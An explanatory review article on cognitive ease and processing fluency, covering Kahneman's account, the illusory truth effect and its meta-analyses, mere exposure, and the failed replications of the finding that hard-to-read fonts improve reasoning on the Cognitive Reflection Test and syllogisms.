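# Cognitive ease and strain: how the felt ease of processing affects judged truth

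## What cognitive ease is, and how it produces familiarity and liking

Cognitive ease is the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for the feeling that thinking is going smoothly and needs no extra effort. Research papers usually call it processing fluency, a term that also covers how easily a mind takes in, recalls or thinks about something. Kahneman gathered the findings in chapter 5 of *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), his book on judgment for general readers, and argued that people treat the feeling as evidence about things it may have nothing to do with, such as whether a statement is true.

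In *The face of illusory truth* (Stump, Wüstenberg and colleagues, 2025), participants read statements in German that most people cannot check from memory, such as the false claim that a queen bee lays an average of 500 eggs a day. They sorted some of the statements by topic and ten minutes later judged a mixture of those and new ones, knowing that some were false. They judged about 54% of the new statements true, compared with about 75% of the ones they had already read. Psychologists call this increase the illusory truth effect, and *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (2026) pooled 182 studies of it.

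### Kahneman's account

Kahneman divides thinking into two kinds. System 1 is fast, automatic thinking, such as reading a word or recognising a face. System 2 is slow, effortful thinking, such as multiplying 17 by 24. Neither corresponds to a place in the brain. On his account, System 1 continually assesses how hard the current mental work is, on a scale from easy to strained, and strain brings in System 2. The claim that strain brings in System 2 has a troubled history, much of it about hard-to-read fonts, which a later section covers.

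Shortform's *Mere Exposure Effect*, a commercial summary of the book, lists four things that push the assessment towards ease: repeated experience, clear display, a primed idea and a good mood. A primed idea is one that something has just brought to mind. For example, the word "butter" takes less effort to read after "bread". In Kahneman's scheme, ease in turn makes whatever the person is looking at feel familiar, true, good and effortless.

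All four causes produce the same feeling of ease, so a person can't tell from the feeling which one is responsible. Kahneman's example, which the LitCharts study guide to *Thinking, Fast and Slow* retells, is a driving test he took after moving to a new state. He knew some of the answers from years of driving. On some of the other questions, he went by how easy an answer felt.

The scheme links four causes to four effects, which makes sixteen pairings, and an experiment usually tests one of them. Each pairing therefore needs its own evidence. For example, good evidence that repetition makes statements feel true is not evidence that a good mood does the same.

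### The theory underneath: feelings as information

The scheme is based on feelings-as-information, a theory from social psychology that Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore developed in the 1980s to explain how moods sway opinions. In *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, Schwarz (2018) explains how the theory applies to ease.

Cognitive ease is a feeling that comes from how easily the mind processes something. Clear print, a familiar accent or a long look at a word produces perceptual fluency, the ease of seeing or hearing something. A simple message, or one that fits what a person already knows, produces conceptual fluency, the ease of understanding what something means. Schwarz holds that the two feel much the same. Facial expression can also contribute to the feeling, since people who tense their brow while trying to remember something find remembering harder.

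The person then takes the feeling to be about whatever they are judging. Schwarz's example is an experiment he ran with Hyunjin Song, in which people read instructions for an exercise routine. Those who got a hard-to-read font mistook the difficulty of reading for difficulty in the exercise and expected the routine to be demanding, while those who got a clear font were happy to try it.

To judge something from how easy it feels, people need a belief about what ease means, and the question they are asked usually determines which belief they use. When an experimenter asks whether a word appeared earlier, people rely on the belief that words they have seen before are easier to read, so a new word in clear print seems old. When asked how long a word stayed on the screen, they rely on the belief that words shown for longer are easier to read, so a word they have seen before seems to have stayed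 up longer. Schwarz calls the first error an illusion of memory and the second an illusion of perception. Both beliefs are correct, but people misapply them here because the ease came from clear print in the first case and earlier exposure in the second.

The last part of the theory is discounting, which means that people stop using the feeling as evidence, or use it less, when they notice its real source. Nathan Novemsky and colleagues found in 2007 that a hard-to-read font no longer swayed people's choices once they realised the font was causing the difficulty. Stump and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier experiment of theirs, in which participants who had an irrelevant explanation for any change in their feelings showed a smaller illusory truth effect. Discounting is probably the theory's most useful prediction, because if clear print acted on belief directly, knowing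 about the print should make no difference.

People notice changes in ease more than a steady level of it, so experiments that give the same person a mix of easy and hard items tend to find larger effects. Because the theory allows the same feeling to support different and even opposite conclusions, depending on the belief, a researcher can explain almost any result afterwards by choosing a suitable belief. A result can count against the theory only if researchers name the belief in advance.

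### Effect sizes

Researchers compare experiments that use different scales by reporting an effect size, written *d* or *g*, which is the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. (*g* includes a slight correction for small samples.) By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With a *d* of 0.5, a person picked at random from the higher group scores above a person picked at random from the lower group about 64% of the time. With a *d* of 0.2, this happens about 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

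For yes-or-no answers, researchers often report an odds ratio instead. In the queen-bee experiment, the odds of a "true" answer were about 1.2 to 1 for new statements and 2.9 to 1 for repeated ones, an odds ratio of 2.52. A standard conversion turns that into a *d* of about 0.5.

### Familiarity: the false-fame experiments

Kahneman shows readers three made-up names, including David Stenbill and Monica Bigoutski. He suggests that a few days later, readers would be likely to mistake these people for minor celebrities. The idea comes from experiments by Larry Jacoby's group at McMaster University.

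Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley (1989), in *Becoming Famous Without Being Recognized*, had students read names aloud from a screen. The students later judged whether each name on a longer list belonged to someone famous. The list mixed moderately famous names, such as Christopher Wren, with non-famous ones, such as Sebastian Weisdorf. In an experiment with 64 students, reading a non-famous name earlier raised the chance that a student would call it famous from about 14% to 25%.

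Conscious memory could also explain that result. Half the names on the first list were famous, so a student who remembered reading a name might have guessed that it was famous. So in the next experiment, with 40 students, the first list held only non-famous names, and the researchers told the students this before the fame test. Anyone who remembered reading a name could then rule it out. Half the students read the list with full attention, and the others read it while listening for runs of three odd numbers in a stream of digits. A further experiment, with 32 students, moved the listening task to the fame test.

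| Condition | New non-famous names called famous | Non-famous names read earlier and called famous |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention while reading | 31% | 19% |
| Divided attention while reading | 17% | 27% |
| Full attention while judging | 18% | 13% |
| Divided attention while judging | 14% | 28% |

With full attention, the students used their memory of the list to reject the names on it. With divided attention, the pattern reversed because the names still felt familiar but the students often could not recall why, and took the familiarity for fame. This shows that discounting familiarity takes effort. A companion study from the same year found that a longer delay between reading and judging can have much the same effect as distraction, which is why a few days must pass in Kahneman's example.

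The samples are small, and in the last experiment Jacoby and colleagues left out eleven students who did poorly on the listening task. Those students answered much as the full-attention group did, so the result holds only for people who really did divide their attention. The findings also support the claim about ease only indirectly, because the researchers varied whether a student had read a name, not how easy the name was to read. More direct evidence comes from the clear-print work that Schwarz describes, in which legibility alone made new words seem old.

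### Liking: mere exposure

Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, proposed that people come to like a thing just by encountering it repeatedly, even without a reward. Part of his evidence was correlational. In 126 of 154 pairs of opposites, such as "able" and "unable", the word that most students preferred was also the more common one in print. Zajonc conceded that such correlations don't establish the direction of cause, since people may like roses because there are many of them, or grow many because they like them.

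His experiments dealt with that problem. Seventy-two people saw and pronounced seven-letter nonsense words, which he presented as Turkish, for about two seconds at a time. Each person saw some words 25 times, others 10, 5, 2 or 1 times, and two words not at all. They then guessed, on a seven-point scale, whether each word meant something good or bad. Each word was shown at every frequency, to different people, so a pleasant-sounding word could not produce the result. All twelve words got better ratings from the people who had seen them more often, which would happen by chance about once in 4,000 tries.

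Zajonc realized that people might like the frequent words because practice had made them easier to pronounce. Words that a separate group of 22 students found easier to say did tend to get better ratings (a correlation of 0.46). He therefore repeated the experiment with Chinese-like characters that nobody could pronounce, and ratings again rose with repeated showings for all but one character. The ratings rose with the logarithm of the number of showings, so going from one showing to ten raised them about as much as going from ten to a hundred.

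The mere exposure effect has held up, but more exposure does not always increase liking. Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017), in *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, fitted 268 curves from 81 articles and found an inverted U, with liking rising and then falling as exposure increases. The pattern held for things people see but not for things they hear. According to the summary of earlier work in *Headlines win elections*, a 2023 experiment on fictitious news media and voting, about ten showings tend to produce a reliable effect, and thirty or more can reverse it for some kinds of material. Ease alone doesn't readily explain the downturn, because a thirtieth showing should be at least as easy to take in as a tenth. Something else, perhaps boredom, must also contribute. Montoya and colleagues concluded that existing models do not adequately explain the findings.

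One rival explanation is salience, or how much something stands out from its surroundings. Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, replicated the basic effect of exposure on liking, and in their analyses salience accounted for more of it than ease did. They also separated how often an item appeared from how often it appeared relative to other items, and only relative frequency had a significant effect. Earlier experiments with Chinese characters offer tentative support. Characters that people saw nine times averaged 0.77 on a scale from −3 to 3 when other items appeared three times, and −0.02 when others appeared 243 times, though these figures come from different experiments that may have differed in other ways. Ease could still explain the effect of relative frequency if people respond to changes in ease, but liking also rose when Mrkva and Van Boven increased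 salience directly. Exposure does increase liking, but the role of ease is much less certain.

### What the face shows

Kahneman's scheme also depends on ease itself feeling good. Piotr Winkielman and John Cacioppo reported in 2001 that people's smiling muscles became more active when they could easily make out a picture. Stump and colleagues tested this more recently in the queen-bee experiment, with electrodes on the faces of their 75 participants.

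Ten minutes after the first reading, repeated statements relaxed the muscle that draws the eyebrows into a frown. Activity in the smiling muscle did not increase and, if anything, fell slightly. When participants returned after a week to judge statements they had not yet rated, repetition had no measurable effect on any of the muscles. The illusory truth effect remained but was smaller, with the odds ratio falling from 2.52 (*d* of about 0.5) to 1.38 (*d* just under 0.2).

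This supports "ease feels good" less strongly than it first appears to, because the frowning muscle responds to mental effort as well as to displeasure. A relaxed brow may only mean that the reading took less work. The facial reaction also explains little of the change in belief. At ten minutes, accounting for it lowered the estimated effect of repetition only from 0.92 to 0.90 on the model's scale. After a week, repeated statements still seemed truer, with no difference in facial reaction.

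### Hard names and risk

A better-known claim in this area has held up less well. In *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Must Be Risky* (2009), Song and Schwarz asked people to rate how harmful invented food additives seemed. People rated additives with hard-to-pronounce names, such as Hnegripitrom, as more harmful than those with easier names, such as Magnalroxate. In line with the theory, the explanation was that a hard name feels unfamiliar, and people believe that unfamiliar things are more dangerous.

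Štěpán Bahník and Marek Vranka returned to the question in *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Might Not Be Risky* (2017). They found the difference again with the original names, but not with new sets of easy and hard names. Most likely, something about that small group of original names, other than how hard they are to say, made some of them sound harmful. The claim is not well supported as a general rule about pronunciation and risk.

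### A statistical audit of the book

The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack has tried to estimate how much of the evidence throughout Kahneman's book would replicate. He published the results in December 2020 on his blog, Replicability Index, as *A Meta-Scientific Perspective on "Thinking: Fast and Slow"*. He starts with each published p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no effect. From this he estimates the study's power, its chance of reaching statistical significance if someone ran it again. A p-value of 0.05 corresponds to 50% power and one of 0.005 to 80%.

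Popular books select successful results, which makes estimates of average power too high, so Schimmack applies a correction. If every cited result is significant but the average power is only 80%, the success rate is 20 points too high, and he subtracts 20 from 80 to get an index of 60. He fails any chapter that scores below 50. Chapter 4, on priming, scores 19. Chapter 5, which supplies the most results (55), is not among the chapters he fails. A related method estimates that between 12% and 46% of the whole book's results would replicate.

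A pass on this index is some reason for confidence in chapter 5, but it is not a replication. Schimmack collected no new data and used the same published numbers that are in doubt. A single p-value is so noisy that the true power behind it could be almost anything. Averaging 55 of them gives a steadier figure, but only for the chapter as a whole, so strong results on repetition could offset weak ones on something else. The index also cannot detect faulty materials. Bahník and Vranka got the expected result when they reused the original additive names, and found the problem only when they tried new ones.

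## How ease becomes judged truth

The link between repetition and judged truth is one of the most heavily studied in Kahneman's scheme. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino first reported in 1977 that people rate statements as truer when they meet them again. One example is the claim that in Malaya, the wife of a man jailed for drunkenness goes to jail with him.

Most later experiments work like the queen-bee one. Participants first read a set of statements, often for a task unrelated to truth, such as rating how interesting each one is. Minutes to weeks later, they judge whether those statements and a set of new ones are true. Researchers usually swap the two sets between participants, so that a difference in judged truth can't come from one set being more plausible.

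Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011), in *Fluency and positivity as possible causes of the truth effect*, ran a typical truth-effect experiment. Students saw 60 statements for 3.5 seconds each, did something else for 15 minutes, and then judged 120 statements, half of which they had already seen. The 18 students who got no hint about the first set called about 74% of the old neutral statements true and 39% of the new ones. Whether a statement was actually true made almost no difference. The students also judged old statements faster, in 2.7 seconds on average compared with 3.6 for new ones.

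### The size of the effect

That is a much bigger difference than most experiments find. Steeven Ye and colleagues pooled 366 effect sizes from 31,184 people in their 2026 *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. Small studies tended to report larger effects than big ones, as you would expect if small studies with weak results often go unpublished. Ye and colleagues corrected for this by estimating how reported effects grow as studies become less precise, then working back to the effect a perfectly precise study would find. The corrected effect was a *g* of 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). If ratings are roughly normally distributed, an effect of that size means a repeated statement gets a higher truth rating than a new one about 60% of the time.

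Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021), in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, planned a meta-analysis but abandoned it because too many papers left out the standard deviations needed to calculate an effect size. A meta-analysis published in 2010 had filled such gaps with figures from other studies. Henderson and colleagues objected that studies that report standard deviations may also be more careful and have less noise in their ratings, in which case borrowing their figures would inflate the estimated effect size.

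Ye and colleagues were also missing figures for 136 of their 366 effect sizes. They repeated the analysis using first the smallest and then the largest values seen elsewhere, and the estimate stayed between 0.35 and 0.44. The missing figures therefore make the exact size of the effect somewhat uncertain, but they cast little doubt on whether it exists.

The effect also varies a lot between experiments. Ye and colleagues report variances that put the standard deviation of the true effects at about 0.45, which is larger than the average effect. Most of the evidence comes from a narrow range of materials and people. Three quarters of the 181 studies that Henderson and colleagues catalogued used trivia, and all the published ones came from 12 Western countries.

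### What weakens or reverses it

Ye and colleagues compared the average effect under different conditions. A negative value means that people judged repeated statements less true than new ones.

| Condition | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary statements | 0.41 |
| News headlines | 0.17 |
| Unrelated task at first exposure | 0.42 |
| Judging truth at first exposure | 0.10 |
| General warning before first exposure | 0.34 |
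| No warning before first exposure | 0.44 |
| General warning before the final judgment | 0.38 |
| No warning before the final judgment | 0.37 |
| No cue to truth or falsity | 0.43 |
| Cue that the statement is true | 0.70 |
| Cue that the statement is false | −0.18 |

Most of these comparisons are between studies that also differ in other ways. For example, researchers choose trivia that people can't easily judge, but many headline experiments used real and fake news without picking ambiguous stories, and people can often tell the two apart. The effect may therefore be smaller for headlines because of what readers already know, rather than because of anything about news.

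If people judge whether a statement is true when they first encounter it, repetition has almost no effect on how true they later judge it to be. Ye and colleagues suggest that the question prompts people to recall what they know, so that they later rely less on ease. This protection seems to fade after about two days. People may also remember their first answer and repeat it, which would shrink the effect without making them rely less on ease.

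General warnings that some statements are false made no detectable difference at either stage, but at least one experiment found a smaller effect when people were warned before their first reading. Paying people for accuracy doesn't remove the effect either. There is also little sign that enjoying effortful thinking protects people. The five experiments in *Truthiness, the illusory truth effect, and the role of need for cognition* produced some evidence that people who enjoy it are more susceptible when they get no warning, perhaps because thinking about a statement makes it easier to process later.

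Specific corrections work much better. Telling people after the first reading which statements were false lowered the effect by 1.12, and marking the source as unreliable lowered it by 0.73. Labels attached to false statements made no reliable difference (a change of 0.04). Each figure is based on 16 or fewer effect sizes, so the ranking is uncertain.

The reversal probably depends on memory. When Unkelbach and colleagues told another group of students that everything in the first set had been false, those students called only 17% of the old neutral statements true, compared with 58% of the new ones. They could recognise an old statement and reject it, much as Jacoby's undistracted students rejected names they remembered from the list. The correction may stop helping if people forget it but the statement still feels familiar.

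### Testing ease without repetition

Repeating a statement makes it easier to process, but it also leaves a memory of the statement and may strengthen the links between the ideas in it. Any of these effects could explain why people judge repeated statements as more likely to be true. To isolate the effect of ease, researchers need to make a statement easier to process without repeating it.

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, used colour to make statements easier or harder to read. They showed 229 students 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which stood out against the white screen, and others in fainter colours such as yellow and light blue. The students judged the faint statements true at about the rate expected by chance, and the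 clear ones significantly more often.

The difference was tiny, though. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition and fluency due to color contrast*, put it at a *d* of 0.13, so a clear statement would be rated truer than a faint one about 54% of the time. Effects in later colour experiments ranged from about that size to a *d* of 1.65, so it is hard to say what size is typical.

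Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, followed up a 2008 experiment by Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke, who had reported that a clear statement seems truer when it comes unexpectedly after several faint ones. This setting should favour the theory, because the ease of reading changes suddenly. In two online studies, one preregistered, Aktepe and Heck varied the contrast and the number of statements in a row that had the same contrast. People read the clear statements faster but judged them no truer, and an unexpected change in contrast made no difference. When Aktepe and Heck combined their results with the published ones, the effect of colour contrast on judged truth looked less robust than researchers had thought.

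A defender of the theory could reply that reading speed is not the same as a feeling of ease, or that people noticed the colours and discounted them. Either reply may be right, but the colours were just as visible in the experiments that did find an effect. A defender who gives the second reply would therefore also have to explain why people discounted the colours in some experiments and not in others.

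### Training people to read ease as falsehood

An experiment that Christian Unkelbach published in 2007 provides a different kind of support. He had people judge whether easy statements were true, such as "Aristotle was a Japanese philosopher", and told them after each answer whether they were right. The true statements always appeared in faint colours and the false ones in clear colours. When the same people then judged difficult statements without feedback, they called the faint ones true more often than the clear ones. In a further experiment, the training carried over to repetition, and people judged new statements truer than repeated ones.

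This is hard to explain if repetition raises belief directly. It fits the idea that people have learned how to interpret ease, and Schwarz's view that ease feels much the same whatever its source.

Silva and colleagues found that repetition and clear print are less alike than this suggests. In their first experiment, with 45 students, some were trained on statements where every false one was repeated. They still tended to call repeated statements true afterwards, although students given the equivalent training with colours learned to distrust clear print. In the second experiment, 53 students trained with colours and then judged statements that varied in both colour and repetition. Those who had learned to associate clear print with falsehood kept doing so, but they still favoured repeated statements. In Unkelbach's study, colour no longer varied when participants transferred their training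 to repetition, so they could not tell one source of ease from the other.

Repetition might have the larger effect in such a comparison merely because it produces more ease. In that second experiment, repetition sped up answers by about 0.7 seconds and clear print by about 0.3. Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, dealt with this by asking for two kinds of judgment. They varied colour contrast as before, but isolated conceptual fluency by rewording the repeated statements, so that readers met the same idea but not the same sentence. For example, someone who had read that the second of Gulliver's travels led to Brobdingnag later read that Brobdingnag was the second place Gulliver visited.

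In their second experiment, 102 people saw each statement for five seconds and only then learned whether to rate how true it was or how pretty it looked. Both scales ran from 1 to 6.

| Judgment | Repeated content | New content | Clear print | Faint print |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 4.61 | 3.79 | 4.32 | 4.08 |
| Beauty | 3.54 | 3.38 | 4.10 | 2.82 |

Repeated content affected judged truth more than clear print did, but clear print had a far larger effect on judged beauty. Clear print's smaller effect on truth therefore can't be explained just by its being a weak source of ease. People seem to give more weight to ease of understanding when they judge what a statement means, and to ease of seeing when they judge how it looks. Clear print still raised judged truth slightly in both experiments, which conflicts with Aktepe and Heck. Together, the colour studies support at most a small effect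 that doesn't reliably appear.

Ease doesn't seem to raise judged truth through a pleasant feeling either. Unkelbach and colleagues included pairs of invented statements that differed only in tone, such as one about how many climbers succeed on a certain mountain each year and one about how many die on it. Repetition raised judged truth by a similar amount for the positive and negative versions.

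### A rival account: links in memory

If perceptual ease has so little effect, repetition may work in some other way. Referential theory, which Unkelbach and Sarah Rom proposed in 2017, holds that a statement seems true when it calls up many connected ideas from memory and those ideas fit together. Reading that a queen bee lays a certain number of eggs links the bee to the number, so the sentence fits better with memory the next time.

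The two theories make different predictions about statements that are easy to process but conflict with something a person has read. In one of Unkelbach and Rom's experiments, which Vogel and colleagues describe, people first read that Othello was Verdi's last opera and later judged the statement that Falstaff was his last opera. The shared words made the second statement faster to process, but people judged it less true. If only ease mattered, they should have judged it truer.

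Vogel and colleagues reply that response times reflect both how easy a sentence is to see and how easy it is to understand. The Falstaff sentence might be easy to read but hard to fit with what the person remembers, in which case its conceptual fluency would be low. This reply keeps a role for ease. But if conceptual fluency means how easily a statement fits with existing knowledge, the two theories now describe nearly the same process, and an experiment can't decide between them without a separate measure of conceptual fluency.

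Referential theory explains the effect of corrections more easily, because learning that a statement is false could leave a link that counts against it. It doesn't obviously explain why clear print would make a statement seem truer, since clear print adds no links between ideas. That would be a serious weakness if the colour effect were well established, but the recent failure to find the effect makes the weakness less serious. Ye and colleagues treat the theories as compatible. They found that repetition raises the judged truth of reworded statements at least as much as that of exact copies. This fits both theories, although it suggests that any ease involved comes mainly from the meaning.

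### Whether knowledge protects

In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found that repetition raised judged truth even for statements that contradicted common knowledge, such as "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth". Psychologists had long assumed that repetition sways people only when they don't know the answer.

They then compared two models of how people reach an answer. Both use three probabilities. *K* is the chance that a person retrieves and uses the relevant knowledge, *F* is the chance that the person relies on ease, and *G* is the chance that the person guesses "true" after using neither.

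In the knowledge-first model, a person who retrieves the answer uses it, so a false statement can pass as true only if retrieval fails. The person then either goes by ease or guesses:

P("true") = (1 − *K*)(*F* + (1 − *F*)*G*)

In the ease-first model, a person who relies on ease answers "true" without consulting memory. Knowledge gets a chance only in the remaining cases:

P("true") = *F* + (1 − *F*)(1 − *K*)*G*

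Suppose *K* is 0.6, *F* is 0.2 and *G* is 0.5. The knowledge-first model gives 0.4 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 0.24. The ease-first model gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.36. The gap always equals *K* × *F*, the share of cases in which the person knows better but relies on ease.

Repetition raises *F*. The table shows the effect of doubling *F* to 0.4, first with knowledge unchanged and then for a statement that almost everyone knows is false.

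| Knowledge (*K*) | Model | New statement called true | Repeated statement called true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Knowledge first | 24% | 28% |
| 0.6 | Ease first | 36% | 52% |
| 0.95 | Knowledge first | 3% | 3.5% |
| 0.95 | Ease first | 22% | 41.5% |

The models' predictions differ most for statements that people are sure are false. Repetition should hardly affect how true these statements seem if people consult their knowledge first, but it should have a strong effect if they rely on ease first.

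Fazio and colleagues found that the ease-first model fitted their data better. In *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (*Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, December 2025), Shechter and Klauer argue that the comparison was unfair. In the original knowledge-first model, ease (*F*) and guessing (*G*) can't be estimated separately, because an *F* of 0.2 with a *G* of 0.5 makes the same predictions as an *F* of 0.5 with a *G* of 0.2. The model also assumed that people use knowledge equally well on true and false statements. Shechter and Klauer think it is harder to use on false ones, because a person must retrieve the right fact and then notice that the statement conflicts with it.

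They revised the model to allow for this and reanalyzed seven earlier data sets. Neither model fit the data clearly better. Part of the reason may be that Fazio and colleagues counted a false statement as known if as few as 60% of people in an earlier test had answered it correctly, which leaves considerable doubt about whether any given participant knew it.

Shechter and Klauer therefore ran an experiment with 198 people that included blatantly false statements. The effect of repetition on judged truth had a *d* of 0.37 for true statements, 0.25 for plausible false ones and 0.17 for blatantly false ones. The knowledge-first model fitted these results well, but the ease-first model did not, even when the researchers let repetition add less ease to implausible statements.

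In their second experiment, 126 students saw either a helpful fact or an irrelevant one before each statement. For the claim that a helicopter is an airplane without an engine, for example, the helpful fact was that helicopters need fuel and gliders don't. The helpful facts made answers much more accurate but did not reduce the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fitted the data better than the ease-first model, but this time its fit was poor. Repetition also had a larger effect on true statements than on false ones, the opposite of what both models predict. Together, the two experiments provide stronger evidence against the ease-first model than for the knowledge-first one.

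Both models also assume that a single process determines each answer. People might instead combine what they know with how easy a statement feels to process, so that knowing a statement is false makes it seem less true, but repeating it still makes it seem somewhat truer. Age may affect how much people rely on each, since Brashier, Umanath and colleagues (2017) found in *Competing cues* that older adults relied on their knowledge even when repetition had made a false statement easy to process.

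The results in *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues, 2024) fit the idea of a combined judgment. The larger of the two experiments used only eight climate claims, and the researchers excluded 77 of its 197 participants for looking up answers or failing a bot check. Among the 110 remaining participants who accepted climate science, new sceptical claims averaged 3.02 on a six-point truth scale, and new claims in line with climate science averaged 3.87. When participants had read the sceptical claims once before, the average rose to about 3.65, and ratings of the claims they already agreed with rose by a similar amount.

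## Whether strain makes people think harder

Most experiments on Kahneman's claim that cognitive strain activates System 2 have used print that is hard to read. The idea is that readers mistake the strain of reading faint print for difficulty in the problem, so they engage System 2, reject a wrong first answer and find a better one.

The findings on ease and truth don't establish whether strain makes people think harder. People could trust a hard-to-read statement less without thinking about it any more carefully.

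### The Cognitive Reflection Test

Shane Frederick published the Cognitive Reflection Test in 2005 to measure whether people stop to check a first answer. It has three short problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best known, people must work out the price of a ball that is $1.00 cheaper than a bat, when the two together cost $1.10.

The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. If the ball costs *x* cents, the bat costs *x* + 100, so 2*x* + 100 = 110 and *x* is 5. The tempting answer of 10 cents is wrong because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

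In the widgets problem, 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, and the question is how long 100 machines would take to make 100. The answer is 5 minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time, but the tempting answer is 100. In the last problem, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and the question is how long it takes to cover half the lake. Although 24 days is tempting, the answer is 47, because the patch doubles on the last day.

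People who think the test is harder tend to score higher, which suggested that making it seem harder might raise scores. But the correlation could also arise because people who notice the trap in a problem are likely both to find it harder and to solve it.

Adam Alter, Daniel Oppenheimer and colleagues tested this idea on 40 Princeton students in a study published in 2007. Half the students got the problems in black 12-point type, and the other half got them in smaller, pale grey italics. Students who read the black type averaged 1.90 correct answers out of 3, while those who read the grey italics averaged 2.45, an effect size (*d*) of 0.71. Kahneman describes the same result as a fall in the share of students who made at least one mistake, from 90% (18 of 20) to 35% (7 of 20).

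### Seventeen studies of the same test

Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don’t Help People Solve Math Problems*, combined this experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, 13 of which they ran themselves. Across all 17 studies, 7,367 people averaged 1.43 correct answers with clear print and 1.42 with hard-to-read print. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.06 fewer correct answers with hard-to-read print to 0.05 more. Only the original study found a significant benefit. Scores with hard-to-read print were higher in five of the 16 replications, lower in ten and the same in one.

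One online study supplied 70% of the participants, but the conclusion holds without it. The other studies together average about 1.57 with clear print and 1.53 with hard-to-read print. The online study's hard-to-read print was also difficult enough, as participants rated its difficulty 3.7 out of 5, compared with 1.8 for the clear print. A separate group had rated the original faint print 3.1.

The scores on each problem suggest what went wrong in the original study.

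| Studies | Print | Bat and ball | Widgets | Lily pads | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | Clear | 80% | 20% | 90% | 1.90 |
| Original study | Hard to read | 75% | 80% | 90% | 2.45 |
| All 17 studies | Clear | 42% | 45% | 55% | 1.43 |
| All 17 studies | Hard to read | 41% | 46% | 55% | 1.42 |

The original benefit came entirely from the widgets problem, which only 4 of the 20 students with clear print solved. In a separate sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved it. Meyer and colleagues concluded that the clear-print group had done unusually badly by chance. If half of that group had solved the problem, their average score would have been 2.20, and the p-value for the difference between the groups would have been 0.36 instead of 0.03. The same bad luck explains much of Kahneman's figure of 90% for clear-print students who made at least one mistake, because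 the 16 who missed the widgets problem were already 80% of the group.

This explanation of the first result came after the fact, and the other group's 80% on the widgets problem was also unusually high. But the evidence against the effect comes from the replications, and it would be just as strong without the explanation. Schimmack's audit scored whole chapters, so it could not single out this result.

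Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2021), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, tested whether hard-to-read print failed to help because people were weak at mathematics. Among 310 people, the print made no difference to scores on the numerical problems, whatever their skill with numbers, or on a verbal version of the test that needs no mathematics. In a second experiment, with 311 people, telling them to pay attention and reflect raised scores on the verbal problems substantially. People could therefore do better by thinking harder, but hard-to-read print didn't get them to do so.

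Sirota and colleagues updated the meta-analysis to 18 studies and found that hard-to-read print had an effect of *g* = −0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.03). The data were about 150 times more likely if such print has no effect than if it helps. Since plain instructions worked and hard-to-read fonts did not, each way of prompting thought needs its own evidence, including newer ones such as showing people arguments for and against an AI's answer.

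The original result is still much better known than the failed replications. In *The study that just won't die*, Collins (2025) counted 1,442 citations of the 2007 paper, compared with 349 and 139 for the two main papers reporting them. He wrote the post after a *Harvard Business Review* article recommended putting AI transcripts in hard-to-read fonts to help people catch errors.

### Logic problems, a trick question and bets

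The 2007 paper also included an experiment on syllogisms, arguments in which a conclusion may or may not follow from two premises. The 41 participants got 64% right with hard-to-read print and 42% with clear print. These figures cover only two of the six syllogisms, because Alter and colleagues left out the other four as too easy or too hard.

*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment in a project that retested 28 published findings across 36 countries and territories. The original authors advised basing the main comparison on people who took the test in English in a laboratory, since people online could enlarge the text and some translations might need a different font. The effect size, *d*, was −0.03 both among those 2,580 people and among all 6,935 participants, compared with 0.64 in the original study. Counting only the two syllogisms from the original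 analysis gave much the same result.

Song and Schwarz asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although it was Noah who took them. They reported in 2008 that hard-to-read print helped people avoid answering "two". When Meyer and Frederick asked 539 people waiting for fireworks in Boston, 69% answered "two" with clear print and 66% with hard-to-read print, a difference well within chance. This was not an exact repeat, because Song and Schwarz had told people to look out for faulty questions.

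The evidence that comes closest to showing that strain makes people think harder is from bets on American football. A bet on the favourite "to cover the spread" wins only if the favourite wins by more than a set number of points. Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson proposed that people answer the easier question of who will win the game, and so back the favourite too often. In 2006 they found that hard-to-read print reduced this tendency.

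Meyer and Frederick ran 20 similar experiments with about 12,400 responses in all. Participants backed the favourite 61.5% of the time with clear print and 60.0% with hard-to-read print (p = 0.07). The difference was clear only when answering "yes" meant betting on the favourite. Some people may have answered at random when the question was hard to read. However, slower answers accounted for part of the difference, as they should if people were thinking more.

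### Whether strain helps only the most able

In *Disfluency prompts analytic thinking—But not always greater accuracy*, Alter, Oppenheimer and Epley (2013) responded to early failed replications. They argued that strain does make people think more, but that the extra thought helps only those able to solve the problem. Princeton students could benefit, while less able groups might think longer and still get it wrong.

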